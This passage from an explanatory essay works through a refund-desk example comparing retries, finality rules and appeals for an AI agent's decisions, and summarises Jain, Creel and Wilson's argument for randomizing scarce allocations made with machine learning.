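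Naito uses such waiting to show that a mechanism can meet his requirements, but he doesn't recommend it because it would burden people with disabilities and those who live far away. All his evidence is theoretical. In his simulations, a design that combines submission limits with a charge for long or complex submissions postpones overload by a median of three years. The advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to evade the charge within about six years. Naito chose the simulation ranges himself, and no institution has tried the full design. He considers the limit on submissions by verified people the most robust part of the design.

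### A refund desk

Suppose an online shop's AI agent handles claims from 1,000 customers who are entitled to a refund and 1,000 who aren't. On each independent try, it approves 90 percent of the eligible claims and 5 percent of the ineligible ones. An appeal, if the shop offers one, reverses 80 percent of wrongful refusals and 2 percent of correct ones.

| Rule | Ineligible claims approved | Eligible claims refused |
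|---|---|---|
| The first decision stands, with no appeal | 50 | 100 |
| One free retry | 98 | 10 |
| Up to ten tries | 401 | fewer than 1 |
| The first decision stands, with an appeal | 69 | 20 |

Allowing ten tries multiplies wrongful approvals by eight. A finality rule with an appeal avoids most of them but leaves 20 eligible customers without their money. One free retry needs no staff and leaves only ten in that position, but it adds 29 wrongful approvals compared with the appeal. On these figures, a shop that considers a wrongful refusal at least three times as bad as a wrongful approval should prefer the retry.

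The comparison changes if the agent repeats some of its mistakes on every retry. Suppose 50 of the 100 wrongful refusals happen because the courier marked a lost parcel as delivered, and the agent believes the courier every time. A retry can't help those customers, and about 53 eligible claims would still be refused. Someone who hears an appeal can call the courier. If appeals still correct 80 percent of the mistakes, finality with an appeal now does better on both measures.

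The figure of 401 also assumes that repeated tries on the same claim are independent. Most of the models tested so far give inconsistent answers mainly on close calls. If 100 of the ineligible claims had an even chance of approval and the other 900 had none, the agent would still approve 50 on the first try, but only 100 after ten tries. Retries could therefore add anywhere from almost no approvals to 351. The shop can measure the increase by running a sample of its refused claims ten more times on a test copy of the agent, which an airline can't do with its phone staff.

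Appeals also cost money. If all 1,050 refused customers appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes, the shop needs 175 hours of work, which costs $5,250 at $30 an hour. The 19 ineligible customers who win a $100 refund on appeal add $1,900, for a total of $7,150. Ten tries would cost $35,100 in extra refunds if the tries were fully independent. In the example with 100 close calls, ten tries would cost about $5,000, less than the appeals, but the customers with lost parcels would remain unpaid.

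A returnable deposit could reduce the number of appeals. Suppose the shop charges $10 for an appeal and refunds it to customers who win. An ineligible customer with a 2 percent chance of $100 can expect to gain $2 and lose $9.80, so she would lose money on average by appealing. An eligible one with an 80 percent chance can expect to gain $80 and lose $2. If all customers knew whether they were eligible, only the 100 wrongly refused customers would appeal. But some ineligible customers believe they are eligible, and some eligible ones can't spare $10 or don't trust the shop to return it.

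The appeal also has to be more than a second draw. If the shop sends the claim to the same model in a new session and hides the first decision, the appeal is just a free retry. If the shop shows the model the refusal, the model may repeat it. A person or a different model should see the evidence, the first decision and the reasons for it, and should be able to ask for facts that the agent didn't have. The 80 percent in the example is an assumption, which a shop would have to check by having someone independently review a sample of appeals.

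### The case for keeping variation

Repeatable models make decisions more uniform, and finality rules make them more lasting. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that uniform decisions can be unfair and that some institutions should deliberately add chance.

A single AI system may refuse the same person everywhere it is used. Human employers misjudge applicants in different ways, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks can impress another. If they all buy the same hiring model, an applicant it misjudges is misjudged at every company. Jain and colleagues report that over 60 percent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use one vendor, HireVue. Suppose ten employers each have a 30 percent chance of inviting an applicant to an interview. The chance that all ten reject her is about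 3 percent if they decide independently, but 70 percent if they all use one model that gives the same answer every time.

The other concern Jain and colleagues raise is scarcity. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have a claim to a good, meaning that fairness requires others to take account of their need or merit. If two patients need one kidney and have survival chances of 51 and 49 percent, always choosing the first gives the second no chance, even though her claim is nearly as strong. Broome proposed a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. Jain and colleagues add that the scores are too uncertain to justify ranking 51 above 49.

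Such a lottery can reduce the quality of selection only slightly. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, there are places for a quarter of the applicants. Half of the places go to the strongest candidates, and a weighted lottery distributes the rest among those near the cutoff. The average quality of those selected falls by about 2 percent, while the share of applicants rejected by every decision-maker falls by more than 20 percent if there are more than two decision-makers. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records to predict who would stay unemployed for a year and so most needed help. A similar partial lottery reduced the accuracy of that selection by less than one percentage point.

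The argument from scarcity doesn't apply to the refund desk, because the shop can pay all 1,000 eligible customers. Jain and colleagues themselves reject lotteries in criminal trials because a court must judge each defendant separately, and refund claims are similar. The 100 customers whom the agent wrongly refused need someone to look at their evidence. Another random draw would help many of them, but it would give the same chance to the 950 customers whom the agent correctly refused.

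A fair lottery for a scarce good needs a finality rule, because if applicants can draw again, places go to the most persistent instead of those with the strongest claims. Jain and colleagues also argue that the natural inconsistency of human decision-makers can't adequately replace a designed lottery, because its results don't follow the strength of people's claims and often harm marginalized groups most. The same objection applies to sampling an AI model, because the odds of a favorable decision depend on the model's temperature and on how an applicant phrases her request. An institution that wants to use chance should set the odds deliberately, draw once for each applicant and store the result.

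Finality and appeals do less to address the worry about being refused everywhere. An appeal at one company doesn't help the applicant at the next, and rejected job applicants often have no appeal at all. If companies used different models, or chose by lot among several models of similar accuracy, an applicant could get one final decision from each company without meeting the same mistake every time. Jain and colleagues support randomizing among models. But applicants could again look for the most lenient decision-maker. That is harmless when someone applies for jobs, since applicants are supposed to approach several employers, but governments object to it when someone applies for a visa. Sharing refusals between companies would undo the benefit, because one model's mistake could then influence all the others.
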